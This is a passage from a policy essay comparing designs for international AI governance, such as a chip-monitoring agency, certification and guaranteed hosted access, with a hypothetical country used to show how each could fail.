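No government is likely to give up the right to act in an emergency, so the guarantee's value depends largely on how it limits that right. For example, a suspension could expire after 30 days unless the government published its reasons and an agreed arbitrator accepted them. If the suspension lasted longer, the customer could receive the weights of an older model. This would give the supplier a reason to keep suspensions short, although a supplier that feared losing those weights might refuse to sign.

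Sceptics think the events of June 2026 may have been an aberration that does not call for a treaty. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works.

### The designs compared

| | Certification | Agency and chip agreement | Joint project | Guaranteed hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What members share | Markets, help with regulation | Advanced chips, training, joint projects | Profits, models, control of development | Use of the supplier's models |
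| Who votes | A board of frontier and other states, with experts | Member states, probably American allies at first | Countries that own shares | Nobody; governments negotiate |
| How they detect diversion | Audits of national regulators | Chip registry, random audits, remote checks | Control of the project's own data centres | The provider monitors accounts |
| What follows a breach | Loss of the certificate and of markets | No new advanced chips | Loss of AI trade and benefits | Suspension, or a remedy if the supplier is at fault |
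| What outsiders get | No AI trade with members | Ordinary chips and small quantities of advanced ones | Benefits if they stop frontier training, otherwise none | Ordinary access without a guarantee |

Guaranteed access is the easiest to set up, but it would not detect a secret training run. The joint project could prevent most such runs if its members controlled enough of the chip supply, but it would require a transfer of power that no government has offered. The table omits China's World AI Cooperation Organization because it has no inspectors.

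### When one body promotes and inspects

An agency that both spreads AI and polices it may inspect too leniently. Its officials will want to show that many countries use the technology, and each breach they find removes a country from that count. Belfield's agency would have this dual mandate from the beginning, as the IAEA did. Some of the IAEA's technical aid went to countries that were seeking nuclear weapons.

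National governments have sometimes decided that one agency should not both promote and regulate a technology. The US Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave reactor regulation to a new agency, largely because the commission had also promoted nuclear power. In 1996, after a fatal crash, Congress removed the aviation regulator's duty to promote air travel.

An international body would lose some of its appeal if sharing and inspection were completely split, because governments are more willing to admit inspectors from an organisation that also helps them. Under the Montreal Protocol, one committee runs the fund for developing countries and another deals with countries that miss their targets. An AI institution could copy this, with separate budgets and heads for sharing and inspection. The sharing side would send chips only where the inspectors had approved, and the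 inspectors would publish their findings without asking the sharing side first.

That seems the best available answer, but the same governments would still appoint both committees. If the United States wanted to sell chips to a country, it could press the inspectors to approve them however the institution was organised. Trager and colleagues separate the roles further by having a different organisation share the technology, though their certifying body would then have less to offer countries that don't export much.

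### A small club or a broad membership

A few allies can agree faster than 193 countries and trust one another with more information. But Trager and colleagues warn that forming such a club would probably make other states less willing to accept and follow its standards. As a compromise, they propose starting with a small group that intends to expand. Every country would eventually follow common minimum standards, and the club could keep stricter rules for itself. A small club might also speed up wider negotiations, since governments that delayed would know that others could go ahead without them.

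Large negotiations can be quick. Fifty-two governments took about a month in 1944 to agree on the treaty that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization. But they all wanted international flights, and none was trying to keep another from owning aircraft.

The Intelsat method of agreeing on interim terms quickly and negotiating fairer ones later works only if latecomers still have something to bargain with. MacAskill would postpone the permanent agreement for up to five years after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the project's owners might need little from anyone else. A country outside the founding group would be wiser to insist on a fixed date and a minimum share of votes before it helps enforce the interim rules.

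### What inspectors might learn

To judge whether a model is safe, an inspector may need to know how the developer trained it. If a company discovered a method that made training ten times cheaper, the gain would equal about 27 months of progress at the usual rate. An inspector could remember the method and take it back to their own country. Researchers believe that some countries learned nuclear secrets through the IAEA.

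Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators examine AI companies and that an international body examine only the regulators. American officials would examine Anthropic, for example, and Chinese officials would examine Moonshot. This would protect trade secrets, but China and the United States would have to trust each other's officials about the models that worry them most, and they are the two governments least likely to do so.

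Some checks require little trust or secret information. Belfield's inspectors could time the replies from chips, or open a few randomly chosen racks to check the monitoring equipment for tampering. For more sensitive facts, Trager and colleagues cite how the IAEA has handled foreign intelligence since it learned of Iraq's secret nuclear sites in the 1990s. The agency shows this material to very few people, makes them sign confidentiality agreements and punishes leaks. A government can also propose a safety standard without explaining the discovery behind it, though other governments will then have less reason to adopt it.

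Even an inspector with full access to a model could not guarantee that it was safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that Britain's AISI has said current evaluations cannot serve as a certificate of safety. Inspectors can determine much more confidently how many chips a country has and whether it reported a large training run, and they can do both without learning how the model works.

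### How much leverage middle powers have

Most of these designs need the consent of the United States, and some need China's. Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers can get that consent. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), he argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, that enforcing the Act against frontier developers is politically risky, and that international agreements can't bind an American government determined to control AI development at home. He therefore advises middle powers to concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

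Schwab and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 jurisdictions they examined have provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which include risk assessment and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires a developer to evaluate its model. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI can act on their findings.

These figures show that middle powers have made few demands of developers, but they don't show that developers would refuse such demands. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the strictest duties for providers in the sample. A company might comply with Kenya's rules just by writing extra documents, while selling the same model everywhere. Rules about the model itself are more powerful because training a separate version for each country is expensive, but a company can avoid them by leaving a small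 market.

A few countries have much stronger leverage through hardware. The Netherlands could refuse to export ASML's lithography machines, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. MacAskill lists possible threats, including withholding this equipment, selling it to China and banning citizens from working on American AI projects. He thinks governments would consider such steps only if they believed AGI was close. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and the countries that could make these threats rely on American military protection. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* compares access to American AI to the nuclear umbrella, which may have drawbacks for the countries that depend on it.

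Foreign customers also have some influence, because American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. That influence did not prevent the June 2026 order, but several governments buying together could probably obtain notice periods, the right to an older model and a kill switch of the kind Mottley wants. Leicht is likely right that middle powers can't stop a frontier training run in California, but they have a better chance of influencing the terms on which their hospitals get the resulting model.

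### An imaginary country under two of the designs

Ruritania is an imaginary country of 20 million people with no frontier developer. Its hospitals and power companies use a hosted American model, and a foreign cloud company runs a data centre there with 20,000 advanced chips.

Under Belfield's design, Ruritania passes a licensing law and registers the chips. The agency approves its system, and the cloud company orders 20,000 more. In the third year, many of the chips respond slowly to the inspectors' challenges for six weeks. The cause could be a training run or a network fault. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 20,000 chips could complete a training run of about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations in six weeks, which is more than GPT-4 took.

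The agency can't tell from an alarm alone whether a country has cheated. Suppose it has 100 member countries, two of which cheat in a given year, and its test catches 90% of cheats but raises a false alarm about 5% of honest members. It would expect 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so only about a quarter of the accused countries would be guilty. The agency should therefore investigate before punishing anyone.

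But investigating takes time. The cloud company says its customer's work is confidential, and Ruritania's ministry lacks the engineers to challenge it. Before the agency's members can vote, the customer finishes the run, copies the weights and closes its account. The agency can then stop the new order of chips, but this penalizes Ruritania's hospitals and businesses instead of the customer, and the original 20,000 chips keep working. Inspectors could have prevented this only if they had the power to pause suspicious jobs immediately, and using that power would often mean stopping legitimate jobs.

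Guaranteed hosted access fails in a different way. Suppose Ruritania signs an agreement with the United States that promises 60 days' notice before any cut-off, and Ruritania polices illegal resellers in return. In the second year, the American provider sees that accounts at Ruritania's energy ministry are being used to write attacks on power-grid software. The ministry says it is testing its own grid. That same week, hackers shut down part of a neighbouring country's grid.

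The provider holds the logs, and American intelligence agencies have other evidence that they won't show Ruritania. If Washington has to give 60 days' notice, a guilty ministry has two more months to use the model. If Washington invokes an emergency exception and cuts off the whole country, hospitals lose a tool they depend on because of an accusation their government can't examine. An arbitrator might award compensation later, but too late to help the patients.

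A better agreement would let the provider suspend the ministry's accounts immediately but keep the notice period for everyone else, which would protect the hospitals. A few security-cleared specialists from both countries could examine the logs under confidentiality rules like the IAEA's, which would probably expose a clumsy false accusation. Neither measure would do much to stop a guilty ministry that had already downloaded an open-weight model a few months behind the one it lost.
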